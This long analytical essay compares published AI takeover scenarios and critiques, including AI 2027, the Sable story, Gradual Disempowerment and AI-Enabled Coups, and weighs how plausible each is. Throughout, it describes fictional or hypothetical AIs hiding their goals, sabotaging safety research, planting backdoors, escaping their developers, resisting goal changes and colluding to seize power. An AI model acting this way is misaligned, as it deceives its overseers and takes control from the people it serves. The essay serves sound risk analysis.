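Humanity loses through an engineered disease, which The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes as a kind of mega-cancer. The article notes that Sable targets AI researchers first. The pandemic comes in several waves and helps Sable in a largely political way, by giving people a reason to put AI in charge of things they would otherwise have controlled themselves. Sable later becomes superintelligent, with technology that includes tiny molecular machines, and humanity dies.

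In *AI 2027*, rapid AI research inside the company produces the system that then wins over the government. In the Sable story, as Mowshowitz points out, the rapid acceleration comes only after humans are no longer meaningfully in charge. Sable reaches that point as a clever, well-hidden AI that has not yet redesigned itself.

### Do many routes make the ending certain?

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's site, that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Each choice they made may seem plausible in isolation, but just a few such choices make any particular path very unlikely. They are confident about the ending because they think many paths lead to it. Mowshowitz compares this to chess, where you can be sure that a much stronger player will beat you without knowing which moves they will play. *AI 2027* uses a similar comparison more modestly, to explain why its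 later chapters are guesses.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thinks the story contains a statistical mistake. In a review quoted in Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he says the story requires AIs to decide to build biological weapons and to blackmail everyone in their way, everyone to give in, and the authorities to notice none of it. He argues that so many improbable events are very unlikely to all happen. Mowshowitz replies that they don't all have to happen, because Sable expects many of its moves to fail and has other options ready.

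If each complete route to power has only a 10% chance of working, and an AI can try ten routes that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With twenty routes it is about 88%, so showing that one of them would fail would make little difference.

But suppose every route depends on the same condition, such as no other AI being strong enough to interfere, and this condition has a 50% chance of holding. If each route still has a 10% chance overall, it has a 20% chance when the condition holds. Ten routes then give 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 45%, and adding more routes can't raise the total above 50%. So the likelihood of the shared condition matters much more than whether Sable could really get money in a particular way.

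Mowshowitz, who agrees with the book's thesis but would add "probably" before "dies", identifies three hard steps in the story. Sable's many running instances have to work together towards one goal, Sable has to get well ahead of every other AI, and it has to avoid being found out in a way that sets off a coordinated response. Having several ways to make money doesn't help Sable with any of these.

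Mowshowitz expects that plenty of people would suspect something was going horribly wrong, but that this wouldn't change much, so he doesn't think the AI's need to avoid a coordinated response would save us. The book's example is leaded petrol, which people kept using for a long time despite many clear warnings because nobody had definitive proof of the harm. This is a fair point about slow harms with an industry behind them. Governments might well react faster to an AI that was breaking into companies, though they would first need to know that an AI was responsible.

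Jakub Kraus, who reviewed the book for Lawfare, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees with them mostly about the third. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he argues that the road to superintelligence will offer many chances to reduce the risk. If so, those chances could make every route to takeover harder at once, and the existence of many routes doesn't answer that objection.

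*A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that optimists also depend on a conjunction, because racing to build superintelligence is safe only if several hopeful claims are all true. It argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them together, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher Will MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He's right, since a 10% risk might be reason enough not to build superintelligence but wouldn't justify the book's title.

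The many-routes argument is also hard to refute, because its defenders can answer an objection to one route by pointing to another. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their reply to the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The title is too harsh if it covers the whole argument, because we can observe, for example, whether one company's AI pulls far ahead of the rest or how often developers catch their models misbehaving. A defender of the book should be willing to say which such observations would make its ending less likely.

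### What reviewers found implausible

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027*, recommended the book but was unhappy with its story. Arnold quotes him as saying that it read like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". Alexander wasn't sure whether the problem was the writing or the authors' different assumptions. He also thought the story relied too heavily on parallel scaling.

Arnold replied that a story containing a real superintelligence could hardly be less like science fiction than this one. He said the takeover uses only technologies that already exist in some form, and that Sable's jump in ability is roughly what current trends would produce if they continued. Companies that find a promising method tend to try it next with a lot more computing power.

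Yudkowsky and Soares say on the book's site, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, that they aimed for an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and skipped from the start of the story's first chapter to the events of its last. They also argue that real life is often stranger than fiction. Their example is a real headline about Elon Musk's company xAI, which released a pornographic anime companion and won a Defense Department contract while its chatbot, Grok, was still identifying as Adolf Hitler. But the fact that strange things happen doesn't make any particular strange event likely, so this is a better defence of the story's tone than of its events.

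The replies about parallel scaling are more convincing. Mowshowitz sees early signs of something similar in Deep Think, a Google DeepMind system that appeared after the story was written. AI in Context removed parallel scaling from its video, where Sable runs as many separate copies of something like a scaled-up current language model, and the plot still works. This shows that the story can be written without parallel scaling, but not how likely its events are.

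In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argues that the story relies on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention in two sentences and never defend. In a fast takeoff, the danger comes from a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter. If progress is more continuous, people will get more than one chance to learn from their mistakes. Collier contrasts the story with *AI 2027*, whose proponents expect several competing AIs to become more capable and power-seeking over some years, giving people many chances to catch them.

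Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and Mowshowitz adds that Sable doesn't go through one in the usual sense of an AI rapidly improving itself. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier answered that Sable still wakes up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape, and takes over within months. Collier seems to be right on this point. Sable doesn't rewrite itself before it escapes, but its abilities jump far beyond what its developer, Galvanic, realises. If weaker versions had shown the same tendencies a year earlier, Galvanic could have studied them.

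On the book's site, the authors say they included only one AI of Sable's ability partly because that is realistic. The AI Futures Project's later scenario instead assumes several close competitors. Mowshowitz thinks that several similarly powerful AIs make things more dangerous, since companies have less room to invest in safety. That may be true of the race as a whole, but rivals could make Sable's escape harder. A rival company's AI could notice its activities or offer to help track it down, so an escaped AI would have to evade the rival AIs, make a deal with them or cripple them.

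### Greenblatt's ranking of takeover routes

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, described the main takeover routes in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2025, before either story appeared. An AI far beyond human ability might invent overwhelming new technology. It might also manipulate people into acting wildly against their own interests, though he wasn't sure this would ever be possible. A less capable AI could escape, build up its own industrial base and then attack. Or countries might build robot armies to compete with each other, and the AIs running them could suddenly seize power.

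But Greenblatt thought that in perhaps "the most plausible story of all", humans give the AIs everything they need. The AIs sabotage the research that might expose them and otherwise behave well. They cure diseases and help industry grow, and people conclude that AI has turned out fine. By the time the AIs act openly, if they ever need to, nobody can stop them. This resembles the race ending of *AI 2027*.

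Greenblatt gave no probabilities for the separate routes, and called the value of intellectual work in a takeover a big source of disagreement. Still, some of the book's defenders rank the routes similarly. Mowshowitz expects that people would probably give AI control straight away with almost no safeguards, and mentions that Albania has already appointed an AI minister. He thinks the Sable story shows that an AI could win even if people didn't do this. Readers can therefore find the story unlikely and still think it matters, because it tests whether refusing to give AI control would be enough.

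Like Lifland, Greenblatt thought an AI might move early if its developer was likely to replace it with a model that had different goals. Greenblatt also mentioned that an AI might move early because humans could get organised, or because it was impatient.

### What an escaped AI has to do for itself

Agent-5 has to hide its goals but not its existence. OpenBrain pays for its electricity and chips, and officials ask for its advice. Sable has to hide where it is running and where its money comes from. It needs human helpers who either don't know whom they are working for or won't tell anyone, so it depends on persuasion more than Agent-5 does. Researchers have begun to measure AI persuasion in experiments. Sable also gives up access to the company's largest computers, the advantage Lifland stressed, and risks Galvanic training something better.

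Secrecy also makes failure more dangerous for the AI. Suppose each attempt to gain decisive power has a 20% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of exposing the AI and getting it shut down. If it keeps trying until it wins or gets caught, it wins 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) of the time, or about 71%. If each failure has a 30% chance of exposing it, it wins only about 45% of the time. Trying everything is therefore riskier for Sable than for Agent-5, which can usually repeat a refused request a month later.

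Greenblatt argued that an escaped AI that attacks humanity also has to keep industry running afterwards, which takes either robots or people who will work for it. In *AI 2027* the two governments and their investors pay for the robots because they fear each other. Sable has no such rivalry to exploit, so it has to make people depend on AI, which it does by causing a pandemic. Once people have put AI in charge, Sable's position is much like Agent-5's, except that Sable also has to hide that it caused the disease.

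## Scenarios in which control is lost gradually or seized by people

Agent-5 and Sable have aims of their own, and each gets so far ahead that nothing else can stop it. Several writers in early 2025 thought humans could lose control without an AI like that. In some of their accounts, people gradually lose their influence even though the AIs do what they are told. In others, the person giving the AIs orders uses them to seize control.

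### A History of the Future: the AIs obey

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* came out in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027*, and follows real companies year by year. In the story, researchers largely solve corrigibility, an AI's willingness to be corrected, which is the problem that drives the plot of *AI 2027*. The early evidence is alarming, but experiments in late 2025 and early 2026 go well. By 2027, researchers know how to train a model either to accept or to resist having its current goal trained away.

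Anthropic can also change a model's goal directly. In one toy experiment, a model pursues the goal of writing a sad novel so strongly that it hacks through simulated security controls to keep the novel sad. Researchers adjust its internals and get a model that pursues a happy novel just as strongly. Anthropic shares some of these insights with OpenAI and Google and asks the State Department to pass them on to Chinese labs, but the department refuses.

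No lab gets far ahead of the others. By 2028 Anthropic has AIs that are superhuman at coding, maths and many parts of AI research, but they need expensive experiments to make progress and aren't much better than people at judging which ideas are worth trying. Freely available models stay within a year of the best ones through 2027. An escaped AI like Sable would therefore have a hard time, since it would face many capable AIs already competing for the same money and guarding the same computers. In late 2026 one AI uses a cryptocurrency windfall to set up its own business, after persuading a stranger to supply an ID. By 2027 a few such businesses exist, but they aren't very competitive.

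In Rudolf's scenario, people lose control through ordinary decisions at work. Managers like having large teams, so at first they keep their staff, who spend more of the day overseeing AIs. Companies almost stop hiring new software engineers, but this causes little political trouble because it shuts out only a small group of young graduates, who seldom vote. In the early 2030s humans still set the strategy of companies and governments, but they delegate more as the systems improve. Some politicians have already realised in private that, once AI runs the economy, a collapse in population would no longer hurt the national interest. Rudolf calls this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries whose oil wealth frees their rulers from needing a productive population.

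By the end of Rudolf's scenario, a thousand people can give orders to a thousand AIs and every AI will obey, but competition decides which of the results survive and grow. Rudolf writes that humans might influence the outcome more if they understood their world and were still "load-bearing participants" in it. Most of their protection comes from their leaders' self-image, and they have no way to enforce it. American politicians think of themselves as freedom-loving, and China's leaders care about the continuity of Chinese civilisation, so the Communist Party guarantees the existence of at least a billion Han Chinese. Rudolf compares this to Britain in the 1700s, where slavery offended people's idea of themselves as a uniquely liberal nation.

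Rudolf would dispute the idea in *AI 2027* that automated research produces an unbeatable system within months. Rudolf also expects slower industrial growth than Kokotajlo does, and thinks politicians would recognise a company that threatened their power.

The story's obvious weak point is that it more or less declares corrigibility solved. Readers objected that a lab might measure corrigibility by telling a model that it is now free and watching whether it returns to its old goal, which a clever model would recognise as a test. *AI 2027* has the same problem when OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 and the warning signs go away, since the model may only have learned to hide them. Rudolf's deadline for a solution is 2027, so this part of the forecast can soon be checked, but a real lab's announcement would face the same objection.

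A different reply is that obedient AIs could preserve human values without slowing growth much, even under fierce competition. Rudolf answered that more intelligence makes competition tighter and leaves less room for anything that doesn't help an economy grow. The size of the slowdown matters a great deal. Suppose one economy doubles every year for 50 years, while another takes 1% longer to double each time because it looks after people. The second ends up about 71% as large as the first, which is probably large enough to protect itself. If looking after people makes each doubling take 10% longer, the second ends up about 4% as large.

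### Why institutions might stop needing people

A month before Rudolf's story, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out a general theory of how this could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, trained and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second influence may well be larger, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

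In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People buy most of what the economy produces with their wages. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, most people lose their wages and therefore their power as consumers.

Control can be lost gradually without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Employers must follow rules on pay and safety for human staff, but few similar rules apply to AI. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers even more reason to automate. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years could look reassuring.

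Governments depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most citizens to follow the law without being forced. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their populations. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. But a government that taxes AI profits needs its citizens' income less, automated police don't refuse orders, and good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it starts. The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite while largely ignoring everyone else.

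The argument about culture is more speculative. A community that adopts a sufficiently destructive ideology tends to fail, and the ideology dies with it, which has always limited how harmful ideologies can become. AIs that create and spread ideas among themselves would remove that limit. The paper's example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about it online, their writing became training data, and later models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and spread because people found it fascinating, so it only slightly resembles a culture that no longer needs people.

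One institution may not be able to make up for another's failure. If wages disappeared, for instance, the state could replace them with a basic income for everyone, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Meanwhile, the companies gaining most from AI would have more money to spend on influencing politics and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have almost no say in what the economy or the state does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The first could become the second even if no AI turns against its owner.

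Incentives therefore cause the loss of human control that Agent-4 causes in *AI 2027*. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that making each AI follow its designers' intentions is not enough to keep humans in control. This directly challenges the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which officials defer to an aligned AI and displaced workers are content. By the paper's standards, that ending is a case of relative disempowerment in which a committee is temporarily in charge.

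*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this paper and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for leaving out part of the mechanism. It argues that gradual accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs defending because building AI on this scale takes investment, power stations and a fair amount of public order, and millions of people losing their incomes might disrupt all of these.

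The comparison with oil states also gives some reason for optimism. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is one. It isn't a full test, because its citizens still work and pay taxes, but it suggests that institutions built while people have bargaining power can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. The theory is convincing about which way incentives would push, but it is much less clear that people would fail to act while the state still needed them. They could, for example, demand constitutional guarantees or part-ownership of AI companies.

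### Catastrophe through Chaos: several dangers at once

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. Hobbhahn used to expect something closer to a gradual loss of control, but Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) describes a messier path. Hobbhahn considers it the median scenario among those that end in catastrophe, and also thinks it plausible that AI development goes very well.

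The early dates are close to those in *AI 2027*. AI can replace a top researcher in 2027, and by 2028 companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. But at least three developers are within six months of each other, staff move between them, and technical secrets leak quickly. Getting from AI that transforms the economy to superintelligence takes six months to three years, so humans have time to influence events, though under heavy pressure.

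In this story, the danger comes from alignment that only partly works. Companies can make their models useful enough to give a country a major strategic advantage, but they don't know how to align a superintelligence. The models often try to switch off their guardrails or deceive their developers, and usually get caught. When asked why they still use such systems, the developers reply, "Yeah, they sometimes do that. But they are also really good at coding."

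Hobbhahn lists five ways this could end badly:

- Rivalry over AI starts a war.
- A country or a malicious group uses AI to cause mass harm, perhaps with a new pandemic.
- One company becomes too powerful for any government to control.
- One country gains a decisive advantage over the rest and uses it.
- A misaligned AI takes over.

All five of Hobbhahn's dangers become serious possibilities at about the same time. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 41%. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar argument about many routes, but in it a single AI tries one route after another until something works. Nobody is choosing between Hobbhahn's dangers, so if one doesn't happen, nobody deliberately sets off another in its place.

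In Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos*, the main cause is bad coordination under time pressure, and a rogue AI is only one of the things that might exploit it. Hobbhahn would therefore question how heavily *AI 2027* relies on one company's lead and one committee's vote. In his scenario, the military works closely with the labs but never takes them over, and neither side is sure who is responsible for what. This has been the better political forecast so far, since the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic looks more like the confusion Hobbhahn describes than the merger Aschenbrenner predicted.

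Hobbhahn admits that the story is unsatisfying because it gives no single problem to work on. The main objection to it concerns warning shots, meaning accidents serious enough to make people change course. One reader argued that a misaligned AI would very probably kill people well before superintelligence arrived, and that the deaths would change how everyone behaved. Hobbhahn replied that by then even severe loss of life would look small beside the benefits of AI. The reader still thought that dozens of deaths in a single incident would raise the alarm, but conceded that the political response was hard to predict. French voters, for example, have accepted the risks of nuclear power, while German and Italian voters have not.

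### What happens after an AI escapes in CFG's scenarios

*The future of AI* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), explores what a warning shot might do. It presents five scenarios, each with two endings. In two scenarios, Diplomacy and Take-off, an AI escapes its developer's control. In the other three, hackers, dominant companies or governments at war cause most of the harm.

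In Diplomacy, the company FrontierAI uses its model Nova to improve its own cybersecurity, and Nova secretly adds backdoors to critical systems. The company shuts that copy down before it can use them, and new copies don't remember the backdoors. FrontierAI later releases Nova to millions of users and runs it partly on less secure computers belonging to other firms. A user keeps telling Nova to make fast money from cryptocurrency. Nova rediscovers a backdoor, works out that it could earn more without supervision, and copies itself to rented servers in several countries.

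The escaped copies run scams and steal small amounts of cryptocurrency. A non-profit recognises Nova's writing style in the scam messages, and FrontierAI works with US Cyber Command and the cloud companies to shut the servers down. By then the copies have made about $140,000. Nova escapes because doing so helps it carry out a customer's request and, unlike Sable, it has no long-term plan against humanity.

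Nobody dies, but the public is frightened. The President calls for a pause in releases, and governments agree to fund safety research together. In one ending, researchers find a way to detect deceptive models, and an international licensing system with inspections follows. In the other, safety research falls behind, and in 2031 the United States and China both start using their restricted systems again for government science. The scenarios give some support to both sides of Hobbhahn's argument. A small incident can change policy, but rivalry may wear down a pause unless researchers solve the technical problem first.

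Take-off is closer to *AI 2027*. Two leading companies, one American and one Chinese, automate their research, and by 2030 AIs run whole organisations while humans approve their recommendations. In the "Loss of control" ending, small drones assassinate dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours in early 2032. Their replacements all want more robot factories. Most advanced AIs were misaligned in different ways and had been negotiating in secret because an open conflict might destroy them all. They need six weeks to work out how to design a joint successor, Descendent, that will pursue a weighted mixture of their goals. Some of the AIs care about humans, so Descendent leaves people a comfortable network of zones about the size of North America. By 2196 only 220 million people remain.

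In Take-off's other ending, there is no coup and AIs still act broadly in people's interests. People become healthier and richer, but they can no longer follow how the economy works, and many withdraw from politics. This ending reads like a hopeful version of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Descendent closely resembles Consensus-1, the joint successor in *AI 2027*, but the two stories are not independent evidence that AIs would make such a deal. CFG thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their input, though it says this doesn't imply endorsement.

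### People who use AI to seize power

Two of Hobbhahn's five dangers involve a company or a country seizing power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and others, explains how a small group, or even one person, might do so in an established democracy. The report concerns future AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design.

Its starting point resembles that of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Rulers need other people, and those people can refuse. AI workers could remove this check if they were loyal to one leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders. During a crisis, the armed forces might accept robots trained to follow both the law and the president, without settling what happens when the two conflict. A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army, because coups have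 succeeded with only a few battalions when other troops did not intervene.

A chief executive could order the AIs that do the company's research to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive while it appears to serve everyone. That model would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually into systems sold to the armed forces. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does almost exactly this when it makes Agent-5 loyal to itself. If the chief executive had given the order instead, most of the later plot could stay the same.

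Someone plotting to seize power would also benefit from having the best AI to themselves. Few companies can afford to build the leading models, and once AI does the research, fewer employees need access to them. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of human-level AI. A handful of executives or officials with that much help could hack other people's military systems or secretly build their own weapons. They could also ask the AI for advice on weakening courts and elections.

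The report combines these dangers in a short story set in 2030. The US government puts all advanced AI development into one programme, Project Prometheus, under a scientist called Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him and has them give every later system a secret loyalty to him that the military's tests can't detect. When the President tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

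Forethought would worry about parts of *AI 2027* that the scenario presents as safety or security measures. The plan to take computing power from trailing companies and give it to OpenBrain would create the kind of central project that Forethought's report advises governments to avoid unless they need it to reduce other risks. The slowdown ending relies on members of a small committee to watch one another, but the report also recommends independent audits, several suppliers for military AI, and models that refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks.

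The report contains the main reason someone might think human coups are likelier than AI takeover, though it doesn't claim that they are. A takeover like Agent-5's requires alignment to fail without anyone stopping it. A coup can happen even if alignment succeeds, because an AI that reliably follows instructions may follow the wrong person's. We also already know that some humans want absolute power. But a plotter needs unusual access and has to get past colleagues, auditors and rivals before AI has replaced most of them. Nobody has good enough figures to rank the two dangers with confidence.

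Some critics question whether preventing coups should be such a high priority. If a human dictator would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it, a coup that removed a 30% risk of AI takeover would cut the expected loss from 30% to 10%. Davidson rejects the premise, and has argued that one person taking over the world might be worse than an AI doing so. The calculation also assumes that the coup makes AI takeover impossible. If the dictator's AIs still had a 30% chance of taking power, the expected loss would be 37%, higher than without the coup.

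Forethought notes that someone planning a coup might unknowingly use AIs that are only pretending to be loyal. The coup could then succeed for a while, until the AIs took power themselves. This is a realistic worry because most people would oppose the coup, so the plotter can't easily ask others to check the AIs.

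## Critics who doubt that a capable AI gains power quickly

Most critics of *AI 2027* have argued about its dates. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, noticed this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), three months after the scenario came out. He also expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he chose to write about something other than the timeline. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (January 2026), a post on the NeuroLogica blog, likewise found that experts had criticised the timeline most. The post called this a small criticism because adding 20 years to the story would hardly make anyone feel much better about it.

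Critics who say only that superhuman AI will come later do not dispute the committee vote, the advisers, the special economic zones or the final attack, so these steps have had less scrutiny. The argument about dates has also weakened, at least for the first stage, now that the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The more useful sceptics assume that a very capable AI exists and ask how it would gain power over anything outside its data centre.

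### Why capability might not bring power

The best-known answer is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will decide what AI does to society, and that its largest effects will take decades. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

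Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as a better language model, innovation turns the method into a product, and diffusion spreads the technology into everyday use by organisations. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, uses law firms as an example. One person builds a new model, another uses it to power a legal research tool, and someone then has to persuade large numbers of firms to adopt the tool. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because a better model does little to speed up the later stages.

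The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) quotes much of these critics' evidence before disputing it. The critics looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, including assessing the risk of crime and child maltreatment. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A major reason was safety, because complicated models can fail in ways nobody anticipated. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use.

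Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast driving with chess. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they needed more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put cars that drove badly on every road to collect data. Narayanan and Kapoor also considered the rapid spread of chatbots less impressive than it seemed. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

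Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In their view, a brilliant AI could have very little power until organisations put it in charge of something. They expect organisations to require reliable performance in less important work before trusting AI systems with more, and to audit and monitor the systems afterwards. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

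They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about forecasting, a president would have less reason to follow Agent-5's advice on China over that of a good human team.

But a long record of reliable work offers little protection against an AI that behaves well in order to gain more responsibility. Agent-5, in *AI 2027*, would pass every test of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor also left military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is classified and it has dynamics of its own. Their essay therefore omits the military, the institution that matters most to the plot of *AI 2027*, in which fear of a foreign army persuades both governments to hand over so much to AI.

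### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project answered six of the essay's claims. On diffusion, it argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can open a chatbot. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this adoption happened without a decision by any institution.

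Besides, the scenario needs only AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces to adopt AI, not the whole economy. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using their own products. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in mid-2025, more than a year before it does so in the scenario. The team did accept that factories and robots face higher barriers.

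This is a good reply to the claim that diffusion makes a takeover impossible, because a few hundred well-placed people may be enough. The figures are weaker evidence that those people would give up control. A doctor who asks an AI whether a treatment plan is missing anything still chooses the treatment. Surveys of how many people use AI don't measure how many have stopped checking its answers.

The reply then addressed the idea that real-world learning has a natural speed limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours of practice. The AI Futures Project concluded that self-driving cars took decades because AI learns less from each example than people do, which could change. A reader of the post objected that evolution may have already given people many of the abilities that driving requires. If so, an AI would have to acquire those abilities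 some other way, and learning more from each example might not be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people are already close to the best possible performance at some tasks, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for that limit to be at the human level. In forecasting, "superforecasters", the unusually accurate amateurs identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, outperformed ordinary pundits, and teams with better tools then did better still. But the project admitted that forecasting was a well-chosen example and that performance there might be close to its ceiling.

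The two sides came closer to agreeing on the use of audits and monitoring to control AI. The AI Futures Project thinks these are valuable while AI is near human level, and they help save humanity in the slowdown ending. It compared using them against a far more capable opponent to using a secure website to keep out Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies also have good computer security, but they still worry about whether their employees are loyal.

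The last two disagreements were about what governments should do now. Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, whose true probability might be zero, and contrasted it with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replied that nobody has an objective figure for nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The AI Futures Project also argued that a danger 25 or 50 years away would still justify some cheap preparation today.

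### Faster coding, few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) has since provided some of the best evidence for the diffusion argument. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched their work to records of their AI use. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with a programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

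Much less of the extra coding reached other people. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, it led to 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also checked four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

Their explanation is that human effort had become the bottleneck. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. If AI and human work have equal weight (an assumption for illustration) and human effort stays fixed, the standard formula with this elasticity implies that output grows by a factor of (½A⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) when AI work grows by a factor of A. A 180% rise in AI work (A = 2.8) then raises output by 24%, and an infinite amount of AI work would raise it by 26%.

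A company could make its coding agents enormously better and gain almost nothing if people still had to do their part at the old speed. But this bottleneck also gives managers a reason to trust the AI with more. Once extra coding has stopped helping, the only large gain left comes from replacing the human reviewer, so a company might want to do that.

The study is also a better guide to the wider economy than to OpenBrain, because a lab's research code doesn't need customers or a place in an app store, although it needs computing power for experiments. The paper dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover later agents.

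### The sceptics' position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. In 2025 they rejected "fast takeoff" and regarded the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will do more than capability to set the pace of AI's effects on society.

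The title comes from a chart that sorts opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles seriously. Many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics accept the potential but expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Other people recognize the obstacles and want to keep them, by protecting existing jobs and rules from AI. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among the few people who take both seriously. If AI discovers drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, for example, they would ask how to make trials faster and more efficient.

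Kapoor and colleagues also report that AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the gap between these tasks and open-ended work is growing. In their early tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If this gap lasted, OpenBrain would have hundreds of thousands of fast programmers with poor judgement about what to try, and its human researchers would stay important for much longer. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve, so they evidently don't regard the result as permanent.

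This newer position is in some tension with the 2025 essay, in which slow institutions were a large part of what kept AI from becoming powerful quickly. The 2026 article proposes speeding some of them up, but a government that has learned to approve AI's work quickly may also approve a dangerous request quickly. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that reformed institutions can still refuse such requests, and they want society to become more resilient so that its safety doesn't depend on alignment alone.

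The two camps agree about some precautions. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a joint article for Asterisk, they supported independent audits and openness from developers. They also wanted to prevent AI from controlling critical systems by itself or improving itself without supervision. These rules would have made it much harder for Agent-5, the AI in the AI 2027 scenario, to gain power. The camps disagree mostly about whether people in a race would follow them.

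### Buterin: everyone else gets better technology too

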